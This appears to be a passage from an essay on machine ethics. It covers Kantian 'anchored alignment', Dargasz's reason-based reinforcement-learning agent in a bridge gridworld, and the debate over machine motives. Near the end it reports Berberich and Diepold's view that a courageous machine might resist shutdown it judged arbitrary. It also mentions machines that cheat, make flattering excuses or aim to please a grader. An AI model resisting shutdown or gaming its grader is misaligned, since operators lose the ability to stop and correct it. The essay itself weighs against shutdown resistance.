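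Kim and colleagues argue that facts about what people do cannot by themselves show what anyone ought to do. The fact that few people tell the truth would not make lying ethical. Adding the premise that machines ought to have our values is self-defeating, they argue, because people do not want machines, or even one another, to have all the values they observe in other people. A machine that copied us faithfully would cheat a little, make flattering excuses afterwards, and forget some of its cheating.

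One of their examples is a robotic wheelchair that learned to keep to the right by watching pedestrians, and behaved well because they did. In a crowded New York street, they suggest, the same method might produce a "demon wheelchair" that jostled its way through. The designers had used their own judgement in choosing whom it should watch. In their later paper, Kim and colleagues argue that developers need principles to decide which data are fit to learn from, so it would be circular to learn those principles from the data.

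Their solution is a hybrid. Principles come from ethical theory, and observation supplies the facts needed to apply them. One principle is a version of Kant's universal law:

◇ₐP(∀x(C(x) ⇒ₓ A(x)) ∧ C(a) ∧ A(a))

C stands for an agent's reasons and A for the action she thinks they justify. The formula means that agent a can rationally believe it possible (◇ₐP) for everyone, including her, to act this way for these reasons while her reasons still hold. An ambulance driver who wants to use his siren on every trip, just to arrive sooner, fails the test. If all ambulances did this, other drivers would start to ignore sirens, and his would no longer get him there sooner. The test comes from ethical theory, but we could learn from a survey of drivers that they would ignore the sirens.

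McDonald (2022), in *AI, alignment, and the categorical imperative*, objects that a machine would need to understand what people can rationally believe and what they take to justify their actions. He doubted that any machine at the time could do this. Language models have since become much better at such reasoning, so this objection is now weaker. His objection to a second principle, which forbids actions that conflict with other people's ethical plans, does not depend on the state of technology. If two guests both want the last slice of brie, the one who reaches it first has done nothing wrong, even though taking it conflicts with the other's plan.

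Anchoring does not supply a moral motive either. Kant's merchant charges fair prices to keep his customers. His plan passes the test because it would still be good business if every merchant did the same, but his action has no moral worth. Kim and colleagues say that by reasons they mean considerations that justify a choice, rather than psychological causes or motives. Anchored alignment can rule out the cheating an average person does, but it does not determine the machine's motive for not cheating.

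### Building the reasons in

Engineers can build the right reasons into a machine's design instead of hoping that training will produce them. Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024) proposed such a design for reinforcement learning in *Acting for the Right Reasons*, which shares its title with Markovits's article. Dargasz (2025) built and tested a version of the design in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*.

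The agent has to carry a package across a narrow bridge in a simple grid world. People wander about and sometimes fall into the water, where they drown unless the agent pulls them out. The agent might also push people off the bridge if it crosses while they are in the way. It uses rules that link a morally relevant fact to an obligation, and a ranking that determines which rule takes priority when they conflict.

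| Relevant facts | Obligation | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | Delivers the package |
| Someone is on the bridge | Don't push them off | Waits if necessary |
| Someone is in the water | Rescue them | Leaves its delivery to rescue them |
| Both, and it cannot meet both obligations at once | Rescue outranks not pushing | Goes to the rescue, even at the risk of pushing someone in |

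The agent learns the rules and their ranking from a "moral judge". When the agent ignores a drowning person, the judge tells it what it should have done and why, and the agent adds the missing rule. Dargasz used a program as the judge in her experiments, although she envisages people doing this. Her agent did learn the rules and their ranking. In tests on a larger map with three bridges, 602 people fell into the water. The agent scored 568 points for its rescues and lost 40 for pushing people off bridges, which matches the number of conflicts it had detected.

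Dargasz compared the reason-based agent with one that learned from rewards for deliveries, rescues and not pushing anyone. In one test where the obligations to rescue people and not to push them conflicted, the reward-trained agent did better. It waited for the bridge to clear and still reached the drowning person in time, while the reason-based agent pushed someone in on the way. Dargasz argues that the reward-trained agent relied on exactly how long people took to drown in that particular world, which would be dangerous elsewhere. In a different test, another reward-trained agent, which had learned with one bridge blocked, did badly when a different one was blocked instead, scoring 477 out of 1,000 for deliveries and losing 195 points for pushing people.

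Her criticism is fair, but the reason-based agent's rules ignore how likely a rescue is to succeed. When Dargasz made people drown faster, the agent failed to save most of them but still ranked rescue first. A person moved by concern for the drowning would care whether a rescue attempt had any chance of working.

The design provides good evidence of motive because researchers can read the rule that triggered a rescue instead of inferring which consideration led to it. However, the simulation supplies the fact that someone is in the water, which a real agent would have to recognise for itself. Baum and colleagues also distinguish actions supported by the agent's own reasons from actions supported by the reasons that actually exist. If an agent has not yet learned that drowning matters, it can walk past a drowning person and be justified only by its own reasons.

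It is less clear whether the rule is a motive. When it applies, it switches on a separate network that Dargasz trained by rewarding rescues, so the rule gives the agent its reason to start a rescue, but the rewards shaped how it carries one out. Dargasz says that artificial agents have no genuine motives in the human sense.

### What safe conduct requires

Dargasz thinks that such agents can be trustworthy even without a moral motive. We usually trust people who are competent and consistently willing to do what is right, and we expect them to have some motive for being willing. For machines, she proposes requiring only the competence and the consistent willingness. That might be enough for someone who cares only about how they are treated, such as a customer who wants only a fair price.

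This works in the bridge world because the design forces the agent to obey the rules it has learned. Developers can't build willingness into a language model that directly, so they still need to know what motivates it, whether or not a philosopher would call the motive moral. A motive is safe enough if it leads to acceptable conduct in every situation the system is likely to meet. A wish to please the grader fails this test when the grader is wrong or absent. Concern for the people affected would do better, because it gives the system a reason to work out what they need when it has no instructions.

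Berberich and Diepold go further and argue that virtue would make even a very powerful machine safe. A temperate machine would not want to improve itself without limit. It would also not want to remove its temperance, whereas it might rewrite a restriction its developers had added from outside. But the same argument applies to any settled disposition, so if training had instilled a slightly mistaken idea of temperance, the machine would be equally unwilling to give that up.

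They also describe a courageous machine that would accept being switched off for a good reason but might resist if the reason seemed arbitrary. They see some value in this, since a child should not be able to destroy a robot on a whim. But an operator who had noticed a fault and had no time to explain it would be safer with a machine that simply stopped.

Shea sees machines' lack of their own purposes as an opportunity, because people could make AI systems into ever more powerful tools while living things remained the only source of purpose. On this view, giving a machine its own moral motives could be a mistake, because they would make it harder to control.

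How much this matters depends on how good the machine's moral judgement is. A shopkeeper who believes that fairness requires charging rich customers double will keep doing so when they complain, whereas a merely prudent one would stop as soon as he began to lose their trade.
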